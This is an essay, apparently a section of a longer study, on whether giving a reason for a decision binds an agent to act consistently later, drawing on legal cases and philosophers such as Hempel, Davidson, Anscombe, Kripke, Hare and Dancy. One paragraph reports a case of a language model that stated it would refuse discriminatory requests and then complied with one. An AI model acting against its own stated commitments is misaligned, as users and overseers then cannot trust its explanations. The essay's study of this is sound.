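# Does giving a reason commit an agent to act consistently later? Normative and descriptive explanation, in people and in AI systems

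## What is asked when we ask whether a reason binds

To give a reason for a decision is to state a consideration that explains or supports it, as managers do when they turn down applicants and judges do when they rule on cases. The reason concerns a decision the speaker has already made, but people who hear it often take it to apply to later decisions too, and complain when those decisions don't fit it. Whether they have a right to complain, and about what exactly, is a question for ethics and the philosophy of action, and one that has long interested legal theorists.

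Suppose a manager rejects an applicant with two years in the trade "because she lacks experience". The next week, the manager hires someone with one year for a similar post. Something seems to have gone wrong, and there are at least four accounts of what.

The stated reason may have been false from the start. Perhaps the manager wanted someone cheaper and mentioned experience because it sounded better. But he need not have lied. Logins's *Normative Reasons* describes a selector who chooses candidate A and whose own reason is A's skills, although candidate B is just as skilled and an implicit bias against B explains the outcome. A manager in that position sincerely reports how the choice looked to him but gets the explanation wrong. On this account, the second hire only shows that his statement was already untrue when he made it.

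Or he changed his mind. Over the weekend he looked at how earlier recruits had turned out and concluded that a year or two makes no difference. The first applicant was unlucky with the timing and may feel that he owes her a second look, but what he told her was true when he said it, even though he would no longer say it.

The two cases may also differ in some way he did not mention. Perhaps the second applicant speaks Polish, as half the customers do, or the second post comes with six months of training. In the first case, inexperience still counted against hiring but speaking Polish counted for more, while in the second, inexperience hardly counted at all.

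The remaining possibility is that the manager breached a commitment. The reason he gave was true, he still believes in it, and he could point to no difference between the cases, but he hired the second applicant anyway, in haste or as a favour to a friend. The fault is then in his conduct rather than his statement. Only this diagnosis supposes that stating the reason bound him to anything, and a sceptic may doubt that anyone needs it. The first applicant can complain of unfair treatment whether or not the manager gave her a reason, because he treated two similar applicants differently. To find out what the statement adds, we have to compare him with a manager who makes the same two decisions and gives no reason.

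Outsiders often cannot tell whether an agent failed to follow its reason or misreported that reason in the first place. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, discusses *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the 1948 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down racially restrictive covenants on real estate. The Court's reason was that private discrimination becomes the act of the state whenever the state's laws and courts enforce it. In later cases about trusts and trespass, the Court did not follow that reason. Lawyers call such a decision "unprincipled", and Schauer combines the two diagnoses when he explains the word. He says the court was unwilling to follow its own reason, which suggests that it had never taken the reason very seriously.

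### Having a reason, acting on it and stating it

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which an agent actually acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor, a finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax, which the normative reasons still favour, because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That benefit is her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce the tax.

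Normative reasons are also *pro tanto* (Latin for "to that extent"), meaning that each counts for something but a stronger one can outweigh it. A person can have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny, and a stronger reason not to because it will embarrass someone. They can hold back without denying that the joke is funny.

The applicant's inexperience is a normative reason against hiring her if the work requires experience. It is the manager's motivating reason if he rejected her in light of it. Whether he stated it is a separate question, and any of these can occur without the others. He might have the reason and overlook it, or act on it and send a form letter that doesn't mention it. The corrupt Chancellor would surely mention obesity in her speech, and so state a good reason that she has but does not act on. Schauer distinguishes giving reasons from having them, and points out that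 much of the law operates without giving any. Trial judges say "sustained" or "overruled" without explaining why. Juries return verdicts without explanation, so no one can later hold them to a stated reason.

The word "because" can introduce either a reason for acting or an explanation of the act. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, imagines Mary, who says that she is going to London because John is there. If she then learns that John is not there, she gives up the trip rather than looking for another explanation of it. Had she said that she was going because certain neurons had fired, and then learned that they had not, she would keep the plan and drop only the explanation. The same test applies to the manager if he learns, before the letter goes out, that the applicant left ten years of relevant work off her form. If he reopens the decision, he was giving his reason, but if he lets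 the rejection stand and looks for another account of it, he was explaining himself or making excuses.

Freitag concludes that a person's reasons are mental states, such as Mary's belief about John, and disagrees with philosophers who hold that they are facts or propositions. The test works whichever side is right, but it ties only one decision to one belief and leaves open whether Mary must go to London the next time John is there. It also applies only to reasons given in the present tense. Freitag treats "I went to London because John was there" as a report about what explains the trip, so a manager who explains his decision a week later may be doing something different from one who gives his reason in the letter.

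### Commitment and its neighbours

"Commitment" has nearly as many uses as "reason". Philosophers of action associate it with intending to do something, as Alonso (2024) notes in *A Hybrid View of Commitment*, and moral philosophers associate it with endorsing a norm. The manager's case calls for a narrower sense, in which an agent has a commitment when some later conduct would be a breach and not merely a surprise.

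Acting against a stated reason surprises people much more easily than it gives them grounds for complaint. In one of Schauer's examples, a man says he is carrying an umbrella because the forecast is for rain. Schauer takes this to imply that he will carry one whenever the forecast is for rain, which may be right. But if he leaves it at home on the next wet day, his friends will be puzzled or amused, and it would be strange for them to hold it against him. A stated reason supports expectations, but that alone does not make the manager's second hire a breach.

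Suppose the manager had offered only a prediction: "I expect to reject such people." *A Simple Theory of Promising* (Owens, 2006) explains what a speaker owes after a remark like this. A man is unsure whether to join an anti-war demonstration on Saturday, and a friend who has hired a coach wants to know whether to reserve him a seat. The man predicts that he will come, but adds that he has not finally decided, since the morning's newspapers may change his view of the war. He owes his friend sincerity, a prediction that fits the evidence he has, and a warning if it is about to fail, but he does not owe attendance. The manager would likewise owe a warning to any recruiter who had stopped sending him beginners, and could then hire whomever he liked.

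Someone who announces an intention ("I mean to hire only experienced people") tells the listener that he has made up his mind. Philosophers disagree about how much more the announcement does. Owens holds that a speaker who merely communicates a present intention takes on the same duties as one who makes any other assertion. He borrows a case in which someone sells a house, tells the buyer that he intends to build a home for himself on the vacant lot next door, and several years later sells the lot to a person who puts a gas station there. If the seller was sincere and reasonable at the time, and promised nothing, he need not have wronged the buyer. In *How To Do Things with Words*, his influential lectures on what people do by speaking, Austin remarks that declarations of intention differ from undertakings, but a few lines later he says that "I declare my intention" undoubtedly does commit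 the speaker.

Someone who makes a promise owes the act itself, and giving timely warning that he won't do it does not release him. He also owes it to a particular person, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) contrasts with the duty not to harm, owed equally to everyone. The entry quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who says the promisee has "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in the matter. The promisee can therefore release the promisor, which Roth, in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, counts among the distinctive features of promising. According to Owens, a promisor must intend to take on the obligation, which is why adding "but I'm not promising" is enough to avoid it.

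The manager's remark fits this description badly. He did not mean to put himself under an obligation, and it is hard to say who could release him from one. If the rejected applicant told him to hire whomever he pleased, she would be giving up only her own grievance, and a colleague who had heard the reason could still ask why experience mattered last week. Schauer nevertheless likens giving reasons to promising, because both lead people to rely on something the speaker should not then undercut. The demonstration case suggests that the comparison should not rest on reliance alone. The waverer's prediction also invited reliance, since his friend could sensibly keep him a seat, but it gave him only a duty to warn. If reliance were the only basis for the manager's commitment, he could apparently discharge it by announcing in good time that he had stopped caring about experience.

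The manager might try to opt out by saying, "I'm turning her down because she lacks experience, but don't hold me to that next week." On Owens's account, a speaker can add "I'm not promising" to a firm statement of intention without weakening it, but adding "don't take my word for it" to an assertion partly retracts it. The manager's disclaimer looks more like the retraction. A listener would begin to wonder whether her lack of experience was the reason at all. This is some evidence that whatever commitment a stated reason carries comes with sincerely stating it and needs no separate decision to bind oneself, although intuitions about one odd sentence should not count for much.

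The manager has not obviously laid down a rule either. A rule such as "We hire nobody with less than three years' experience" would bind his deputies as well as him, settle cases without anyone weighing the considerations again, and stay in force until someone with the authority repealed it. "Because she lacks experience" contains no threshold and no instruction. Some legal theorists nevertheless treat giving a reason as close to making a rule. Schauer argues that a court that gives a reason announces "in effect a rule", because the reason covers more cases than the one before the court. The legal scholar Sherwin holds that judges who state reasons from which others can deduce future outcomes are establishing general rules, just as if they had announced them outright. But judges have the power to make law. A manager may have a little such power over his department, and a man explaining why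 he skipped a party has none. If stated reasons bind people generally, something other than the authority to make rules must explain why.

We cannot tell from his words alone which of these things he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* observes that "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. "We need people with experience" can likewise be more than one kind of act.

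### What the commitment might be to

Austin has a category that suits the manager better. He groups verdicts with estimates and appraisals, and says that giving one commits the speaker to certain future conduct, as any speech act does and perhaps more so, "at least to consistency". The manager has appraised an applicant and found her short of experience. Consistency might then require any of the following from him in the second week:

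- He must decide the same way. Having turned down someone with two years' experience for lacking it, he must turn down someone with one.
- He must give the consideration weight again. The second applicant's inexperience has to count against hiring, though something else may outweigh it.
- He must account for a difference. He may hire whomever he likes, provided that he can say, if someone asks, what distinguishes the two cases.

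By hiring the second applicant who speaks Polish, the manager breaks a commitment to decide the same way, but not a commitment to give inexperience weight, as long as he did count it against the applicant. Whether he has met a commitment to account for the difference depends on what he says when his colleague asks.

He could do any one of these without doing the others. If he rejects the second applicant for rudeness, he has decided the same way without considering experience. If he weighs experience carefully but refuses to discuss it, he has not accounted for his decision. He could also defend his decision by citing a plausible difference between the applicants that played no part in it. Other people can see what he decided and judge the account he gives, but it is much harder for them to check how much weight he gave to experience.

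Schauer's discussion lends some support to all three, which is a good reason to distinguish them. His claim that a stated reason is in effect a rule suggests a commitment to deciding the same way. His example of a doctor suggests a commitment to giving the reason weight. She prescribes a statin because her patient has high cholesterol, and so acknowledges a reason to prescribe it in all similar cases, though contrary reasons may at times outweigh it. In another example, a donor tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it helps to feed starving children in Africa, and the friend asks him to support another charity that does the same. The donor may be able to answer that the two charities differ in some other respect, or that he is out of money, but he is "at least presumptively committed" to following his reason. This is close to a duty to account for a difference, but a lenient one,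 because being out of money is a fact about the donor and not about either charity. By the same standard, the manager could point to a training budget that arrived on the Friday.

A speaker who gives a reason gives up more freedom if he must decide later cases the same way than if he need only explain why he decided differently. Schauer warns that a court which gives a reason reduces its own freedom in future cases whose facts it cannot foresee, and that a broader reason reduces it further. If the manager must decide the same way, he gives up a lot for the sake of a courtesy, and it would be prudent to go back to form letters. If he need only explain a different decision, he gives up little, but a charge of breach becomes hard to prove, since any two applicants differ in something.

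People now ask the same question about AI systems, because users rely on a language model's explanations when deciding whether to trust its output, and developers may use them to watch for misbehaviour. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that said it would not respond to requests encouraging discrimination, then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-western thinkers.

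## Explaining an action by its causes and by its justification

When the manager tells the first applicant that she lacks experience, he may be telling her what caused his decision or showing her that it made sense given what the job requires. People who explain themselves usually do both without noticing. In the 1950s, philosophers began arguing about whether historians give causes or justifications when they explain why a king or minister acted as he did. Their argument bears on whether the manager's second hire is evidence that his statement was false or grounds for criticizing him.

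### Dray and Hempel

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought that explanation works the same way in every field. To explain an event, we cite the conditions that preceded it and general laws that would have let us expect it. A cold night explains a cracked car radiator once we add that water expands as it freezes and that metal bursts under enough pressure. Philosophers call this the covering-law model, and Hempel held that historians follow it too, if only loosely.

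William Dray denied this in 1957. One of his examples comes from the historian G. M. Trevelyan, who asked why Louis XIV stopped threatening Holland in the summer of 1688 and so left William of Orange free to invade England. Louis was annoyed with James II, but he also calculated that an invasion would start a long civil war in England, during which he could conquer Europe at leisure. He was wrong about the civil war, but we still understand what he did. Dray's view is that this is because we can follow his calculation and see that withdrawing would have been the thing to do if things had been as he supposed.

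Dray called this "rational explanation" and held that it always involves some appraisal of the action. The historian need not approve of the action, and may have to supply beliefs, purposes and principles that she finds absurd. But she has explained the king's action in this way only if she can see how his reasons supported it from his point of view. A defender of the covering-law model might reply that "because" just means that some general law applies. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, an essay on Dray's work, reports his answer that this reply begs the question, since what explanatory claims mean is exactly what the two sides disagree about.

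Dray accepted that an explanation by reasons relies on something general, but he thought it was a principle of action rather than a law. A principle has the form "in a situation of this type, the thing to do is *x*". We have to revise or drop a law about what people do if we find an exception to it, but a principle may still be sound when someone does not do *x*. Dray allowed that when a person often acts against a principle, we should start to doubt that he holds it, though we might still decide that he does and keeps falling short. On this view, the manager's second hire need not show that any part of his explanation of the first decision was wrong, because he may have acted against a principle he holds.

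Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), replied that Dray had not explained the action at all. Suppose we learn that Louis faced certain circumstances and that withdrawal was the appropriate response to them. We then have grounds for thinking that it would have been rational for him to withdraw, but none for thinking that he did, because people often fail to do the rational thing. To get from the one to the other we have to add that Louis was disposed, at the time, to do what was rational. Hempel's repaired version runs roughly as follows:

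- The agent faced circumstances *C*.
- The agent was rational at the time.
- Rational agents who face *C* do *x*.
- So the agent did *x*.

The third line now describes how agents of a certain kind behave instead of prescribing what to do, so the explanation is again an ordinary covering-law explanation. Hempel offered a way to check that the appraisal is no longer part of it. Someone who doubts the explanation will ask whether Louis was really inclined to see withdrawal as the thing to do, and proving that it *was* the thing to do would not answer her question.

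He also doubted that there is usually only one justifiable choice. Imagine that you may draw and keep one metal ball from either of two urns. The first holds platinum and lead balls and the second gold and silver, in unknown proportions, and you value platinum, gold, silver and lead at 1000, 100, 10 and 1. A cautious person compares the worst outcomes and draws from the second urn, where she will get at least silver. A bold person compares the best outcomes and draws from the first, hoping for platinum. Both can justify their choices, so to explain why a particular person drew from the first urn, we need a fact about that person.

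Some philosophers use "normative explanation" to mean an explanation of why an action is right or wrong, which neither man was discussing. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026), a guide to normative concepts for computer scientists, describes an agent choosing between buying a plane ticket and donating to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying for lack of a doctor is morally relevant to her choice, unlike the doctors' average height. Before she acts, we can already use that fact to explain why donating would be right, and the explanation is just as good if she then buys the ticket. Dray wanted to explain the action an agent actually took, starting from what the agent believed and wanted, so Louis's withdrawal can have a normative explanation in his sense even if nothing about it was right.

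Hempel seems to have the stronger position on why the action happened. *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (2008) supports him by drawing on economics, where models of choice usually require consistent preferences (someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water). The paper argues that such requirements are contingent assumptions of some models, and that an explanation by reasons does not have to respect them. We can explain a choice by reasons that the agent weighed badly. But Hempel granted that an explanation may also have "evaluative overtones." He showed that appraising an action does not tell us why it occurred, which leaves open whether a person who explains himself also gives others a standard to judge him by.

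### Davidson's challenge

Even a rational agent can have a good reason for an action and act on a different one, as the corrupt Chancellor did with her sugar tax. Donald Davidson's 1963 article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" centres on this possibility. In one of his examples, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either desire would make the poisoning intelligible in Dray's sense, since each gives her something to say for it. But if she acted only on her desire to get him out of the way, "she did it to save him pain" is false, and we can't discover that by studying how well the two desires support the act.

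Davidson answered that the reason that explains an action is the one that caused it. He took a reason to be a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The poisoner has two such pairs, and the true explanation is the pair that caused her to act. He added that she may be wrong about which pair that was, particularly when one is more flattering.

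Many philosophers of the time thought that reasons could not cause anything. They would have said that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not give a cause of his kneeling. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the dispute, credits Davidson with overturning that consensus so thoroughly that people now often treat the causal view as obvious.

Davidson agreed with Hempel that reasons can be causes, but he thought we can identify a cause without knowing a law that predicts its effect. He was certain that a rock broke a window because he saw it happen, though he knew no law that would predict which blows break which windows. If a hurricane reported in Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported in Wednesday's *Tribune*, some law may connect the two events, but it won't be about newspapers, and it probably won't be about hurricanes or catastrophes either.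 In the same way, Davidson thought, a reason can cause an action although no strict law links reasons of that kind with actions of that kind. The consideration people later call *the* reason for an action was often one of several they had at the time, and we have no formula for how such considerations add up.

If Davidson is right, a listener who takes the manager to be reporting a cause learns little about what he will do next week. Lack of experience may have decided the matter on one Monday, when he was tired and had just spent an hour correcting a trainee's invoices, and may never do so again. His report would still be true. The second hire might make us doubt it, but a cause that had an effect once need not have the same effect when other things have changed. So the people who feel entitled to hold him to his reason must be relying on more than the truth of his report.

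Philosophers who reject the causal view still have to say what distinguishes the reason the poisoner acted on from the one she merely had. A causalist has to explain why one desire and not the other produced the act, and will presumably answer that it was stronger. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* contends that a non-causalist can also say that some reasons move an agent more strongly than others, so the example favours whichever side has the better account of strength. The non-causalist still has to give that account. If strength means how much the agent thinks a consideration matters, the poisoner might honestly rate mercy far above convenience and still act on convenience.

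Other non-causalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, emphasise that intentions are directed at goals, and deny that this can be reduced to causal guidance by reasons. They can test what the poisoner was aiming at by asking whether she would have put the cup away if a cure had arrived that morning. If she would have, she was acting to save Charles pain, and if she would have looked for another chance, she was not. A causalist will accept the same test and say that what she would have done depends on which desire caused her to act. The two sides may then agree in each case about which reason a person acted on, while disagreeing about how the reason is connected to the action.

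Non-causalists are more convincing when they describe what a person is doing when she *gives* her reason. In *Reason explanation*, Manson (2004) treats explanations by reasons as answers that people with different points of view give to relieve one another's puzzlement, and thinks we can understand them without assuming that anyone has a theory of psychology. The manager who says "she lacks experience" is talking about the applicant, not his own mind. Freitag, who thinks that reasons are mental states, agrees that a speaker giving a reason in the present tense is not reporting a link between a fact and an action. On his view, the speaker expresses a belief and shows that his intention rests on it. If so, we might be more inclined to call the manager insincere than mistaken. But Davidson's question remains, because the applicant will still want to know whether her inexperience had anything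 to do with the decision.

### Anscombe's two lists

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates how the same words can relate to a person's actions in two different ways. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both lists, but the man has bought margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record and can correct it by crossing out "butter". The shopper's mistake was in what he did, so he has to correct it by going back to the shop rather than by changing his list.

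Philosophers now call this difference "direction of fit", as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains. When words and conduct disagree, the words are at fault if they were a report, and the conduct is at fault if they expressed an intention or an order. The words alone may not show which they were, as with the remark about being more punctual. Anscombe imagines a student who says, "I am going to fail in this exam". A friend replies that he is surely not that bad at the subject, and the student may have to explain that he plans to fail. If he then passes by accident, he has either made a false prediction or made a mistake in carrying out his plan, depending on which he meant.

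The manager's explanation looks at first like the detective's record, because he made the decision before he explained it and can no longer fail to carry it out. If his explanation also works like a shopping list, it can guide only his later decisions, just as a family might use last week's receipt as this week's list. The receipt itself doesn't show whether anyone uses it that way. To find out, we would have to see what the family does when this week's basket doesn't match the receipt, and whether they send anyone back to the shop.

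### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke argued that this second relation between words and conduct turns up even in simple arithmetic. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) he asks the reader to suppose that she has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that she has misunderstood her own past usage. When she said "plus" before, he tells her, she meant *quus*, which works as follows:

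*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57; otherwise *x* quus *y* = 5.

If she meant quus, she should now answer 5 to keep using the word as she did before. Every sum she has done so far fits both functions, so she can't refute the sceptic by pointing to her past answers. She also can't appeal to a rule she learned, such as counting two heaps of marbles separately and then together, because he can ask what she meant by "count".

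She might answer that she was always disposed to say 125. Dispositionalists propose that to mean addition by "plus" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for it. Kripke had three objections. First, her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she had taken them in. Second, she is disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, the simplest form of the proposal implies that she means some other function, which her answers fit perfectly, and so never gets a sum wrong. Third, even a perfect prediction of her answers would not show which answers she should give. If she meant addition, it follows that she *should* say 125 if she wants to keep to what she meant, not that she *will*. Kripke wrote that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive".

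Dispositionalists have replies to all three. Simon Blackburn, in *The Individual Strikes Back* (1984), pointed out that a brittle glass is disposed to break in endlessly many situations that will never arise, so finite things can have dispositions that cover infinitely many cases. He also proposed that we count the adder's disposition to check her work and take back answers. Someone who forgets to carry but accepts the correction is then making a mistake by her own standards. Kripke had anticipated this kind of reply and objected that some people are disposed to resist correction. If we exclude them by specifying ideal conditions, we have to do so without assuming that they mean addition. As for the "should", Anandi Hattiangadi and others have argued that meaning settles only which answers are correct. If the reader means addition, then 125 is correct, but whether she ought to say it depends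 on whether she has any reason to answer correctly, and she may have none if she is teasing a child.

Both sides need the difference between what the adder says and what would be correct for her to say, but they disagree about what that difference consists in. The same difference applies to the manager, but in the first instance to his words rather than his decisions. If in the second week he starts to count watching cookery programmes as catering experience, he is misusing "experience" or has changed what he means by it. But he might use the word correctly in both weeks, admit that the second applicant has less experience than the first, and hire him anyway. The norm that comes with the meaning of "experience" determines who lacks it, but not what the manager should do about it. If stating a reason commits him to treating a lack of experience as a drawback, the commitment has to come from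 his having used that lack as a reason.

Browne (2018), in *Acting for a Reason*, gives the example of a friend who comes to a crossroads, sees a sign pointing left and turns left without thinking about it. A stranger who knows nothing about signposts sees only a piece of wood with a tapered end, and it makes him decide to turn left. Both turned left because of the sign, but only the friend followed it. If she had turned right, she would have made a mistake, whereas the stranger would only have been affected differently. Browne argues that we can say the sign was the friend's reason for turning without denying that it caused her to turn. He also argues that Wittgenstein and Anscombe did not deny that reasons can be causes, though most of their readers think they did.

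### False or at fault

For any stated reason, we can also ask whether later conduct that departs from it means that the explanation was false, as with the detective, or that the agent is at fault, as with the shopper.

The test is not decisive because, as Hempel noticed, we work out what people want partly from what we think they believe, and what they believe partly from what we think they want. If Henry believes the streets are slushy, we expect him to put on galoshes only if he also wants dry feet and isn't in too much of a hurry. When he goes out in his shoes, we can always keep the assumption that he acts rationally by deciding that he didn't think it was slushy after all. Someone who always did this would never find anyone at fault, because she would treat every lapse as her own misreading of the person's reasons. Hempel thought that we sometimes have good evidence that the person really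 did act irrationally. He may have overlooked something he knows, forgotten part of what he is trying to achieve, or made a slip in his reasoning, and we have more reason to say so if he was tired or rushed. The manager who hired the second applicant in haste could plausibly plead any of these, admitting that his conduct was wrong while standing by his explanation.

The same sentence can be read as explaining an action by its causes or by its justification. Dray took an example from another passage by Trevelyan, about the smoke that hung over London in the early eighteenth century. Trevelyan wrote that it was no wonder King William, with his weak lungs, lived out at Hampton Court when he could. Dray asked whether this means that anyone in the king's position would have done so, or that any *sensible* person would have, and concluded that the explanation is satisfactory on either reading.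 The readings would have led to different conclusions only if William had moved into the smoke one winter for no good reason. Readers who thought Trevelyan was describing how people with weak lungs behave would then have found an exception to his generalisation, while those who thought he was describing what such people have reason to do would have considered the king a fool.

"I turned her down because she lacks experience" can be both a claim about what moved the manager on Monday and a standard for what he does afterwards, and either can fail without the other. If he really wanted someone cheaper, the claim was false, whether he lied or was sincerely mistaken about his own motives, as people in experiments have been. He could still meet the standard by turning down every beginner who applied later, even if he did so only to keep his story consistent. His hiring a beginner as a favour to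 a friend is the reverse case, because the claim was true but he fell short of the standard. If he wanted someone cheaper, told everyone it was about experience and then hired a cheap beginner, he may deserve both criticisms. He could try to escape the second by admitting that he never cared about experience, but his colleagues might reasonably answer that he had let them hold applicants to that standard for a week.

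The two verdicts also depend to different degrees on what the manager says. He cannot make it true that inexperience moved him just by saying so. Anscombe asks whether a person can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. She discusses a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it will poison the people inside, and says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. His case makes it hard to answer yes. The manager's word counts for more when the question is what standard he has adopted, because people can adopt standards by announcing them. But even that may not be entirely up to him if Robert Brandom is right that a person's commitments depend partly on what other speakers may hold them to.

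None of this yet shows that giving a reason is ever enough to put someone at fault for what they do later. The shopper is at fault because his list has butter on it and he didn't buy any. The manager's reason was about one woman and her two years in the trade. He can be at fault over the second applicant only if that reason extends to someone it did not mention.

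## The argument that reasons are general

The usual argument that the manager's reason did extend to the second applicant has three steps. Let *F* be a consideration and *A* an action:

1. Someone who cites *F* as a reason for *A* treats *F* as counting in favour of *A*.
2. Whatever counts in favour of *A* in one case counts in favour of *A* in any relevantly similar case.
3. So someone who accepts both of these must treat *F* as counting in favour of *A* in the other cases too.

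If *F* is a lack of experience and *A* is turning someone down, the manager treated inexperience as counting in favour of rejection. It therefore also counts in favour of rejecting any relevantly similar applicant, and he cannot consistently disregard it a week later. This is so whether or not anyone relied on his words or he had authority to make rules. If the argument works, it applies equally to a man explaining why he skipped a party.

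The first step does not hold for some uses of "because". Someone who says "I snapped at him because I slept badly" is not claiming that a bad night counts in favour of snapping at people. But the step holds whenever a speaker offers *F* in support of what he did, even if *F* played no part in causing it. Schauer describes a widely held, though contested, view that judges often reach a result on other grounds and look for legal support afterwards. A judge who does this still presents the legal grounds as supporting the result, which is all the first step requires. So the argument covers the manager who really wanted someone cheaper, because he too offered inexperience as a point against the applicant.

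### Hare's clairvoyant

The best-known version of the argument comes from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He imagines a clairvoyant who can foresee every effect of every choice open to him, but who has never learned or formed any principles of conduct. Someone asks the man which effects made him choose as he did. He might answer that he just felt like it and could well decide differently another time, or that he was avoiding this effect and seeking that one. Hare thinks the second answer shows that the man has started to form principles, because choosing effects for being of a certain kind is beginning to act on the principle that such effects are to be chosen. On Hare's view, the man subscribes to the principle by deciding for a reason, even if he didn't hold it beforehand, though he need not adopt it permanently.

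Hare thinks that ordinary people do this all the time. "We are always setting precedents for ourselves," he writes. They can also revise these precedents. In his example, a driving instructor teaches a learner always to signal before slowing down. Then a child leaps in front of the car, and the learner keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling. From then on she accepts the old principle with an exception for emergencies. Hare counts this as another decision of principle, even though she made it on the spur of the moment, because the exception covers emergencies in general and not just that one child.

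Hare (1963), in *Freedom and Reason*, treats universalizability as a matter of logic. Someone who says that he ought to do something, but that nobody else ought to do it in relevantly similar circumstances, is misusing the word "ought" and implicitly contradicting himself. Descriptive words work the same way, since a person who calls one tomato red must also call any tomato just like it red. Hare insists that no substantive moral conclusion follows from this. A manager who always holds inexperience against people would satisfy the requirement, and so would one who always prefers beginners because they have no bad habits to unlearn.

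Hare's version doesn't quite fit the manager's case. It concerns verdicts about what someone ought to do, whereas the manager gave a reason for his verdict. It also applies to anyone who makes a judgment, whether or not he tells anyone else. If Hare is right, a manager who sends form letters without reasons must be just as consistent, as long as he had some reason for rejecting the first applicant. Yet courts sometimes withhold their reasons so that they won't be bound by them in later cases.

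### When a court has grounds for silence

Schauer made the argument about courts in a 1995 article, "Giving Reasons", and returned to it in his later book. He argues that a court's reason can apply far beyond the case being decided. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that the segregated schools of Topeka, Kansas, were unconstitutional because separate schools are inherently unequal. That reason covers every segregated school in the country. A reason for that kind of reason has to be broader still. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law against contraceptives because such laws restrict privacy. Lawyers could then appeal to privacy in disputes that had nothing to do with contraception, most famously in the abortion case *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which the Court overruled in 2022.

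The court's commitment is presumptive, like the Oxfam donor's. A later judge may depart from the reason the court gave, but the lawyer who asks her to has the harder job, because his opponent only has to quote the court's earlier opinion.

In 1992 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Supreme Court in a dispute about radioactive waste, said that the federal government may not compel states to administer a federal regulatory programme. This committed the Court, at least presumptively, to the same answer for programmes on every other subject, including ones that Congress had not yet thought of. Schauer thinks that a court may reasonably weigh this loss of flexibility against the benefits of guidance and openness. If the court is unsure how a reason would apply in other cases, it can give a narrower one or none at all. Many appeals courts also write short opinions that are only for the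 parties and set no precedent. These tell the losing side why it lost while leaving the court free to decide later cases differently. Schauer finds little wrong with this practice as long as judges do not use it to justify laziness.

Courts often stay silent for reasons unrelated to generality. In the term that began in October 2006, the Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions and decided 73 cases with full opinions after oral argument, and it could hardly have explained every refusal. *Within the Sound of Silence*, prompted by the Court's growing use of unexplained orders, argues more broadly that giving reasons can conflict with other values of the legal process. The generality of reasons justifies silence only when a court has a reason it could state but doesn't trust that reason in cases it hasn't seen.

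Even then, silence may achieve less than the court hopes. Suppose it explains its decision to the parties in March, in an opinion that sets no precedent, and then decides an indistinguishable case the other way in April. It has still treated like cases differently, and the rules about precedent only make this harder for the losing lawyer in April to prove.

### Reasons that change with the case

Most critics of the argument attack its second step. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that a consideration that is a reason in one case must be a reason in another. He described his conclusions as the "mirror image" of Hare's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016).

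In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy gives an example about belief. If something in front of you looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose you also believe that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision. The thing's red appearance is now a reason to think that it is blue. Dancy stresses that its looking red is no longer any reason at all to believe that it is red, rather than a reason that has been outweighed.

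He calls this view holism and thinks it is also true of reasons for action. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it if you want to protest against the law. It is usually good to return what you have borrowed, but Levine retells an example in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* where you learn that the lender stole the item, and it would be wrong to give it back to him. If the manager's second post comes with six months of training, a holist can say that inexperience no longer counts against applicants, so the manager doesn't need to find anything that outweighs it.

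Generalists, who think that moral judgment depends on principles, can try to repair the second step by building the missing conditions into *F*. The manager's full reason would then be that the applicant lacked experience, the post came with no training, nobody was free to supervise her, and so on until no counterexamples remained. Dancy replies that most of these conditions are not part of the reason. The lack of training is an enabling condition, without which her inexperience would not have counted against her, but it is not a further point against her. The manager left the enabling conditions out, as nearly everyone does, and he might not be able to list them all if asked. People who heard him therefore can't tell from his words alone where his reason stops applying.

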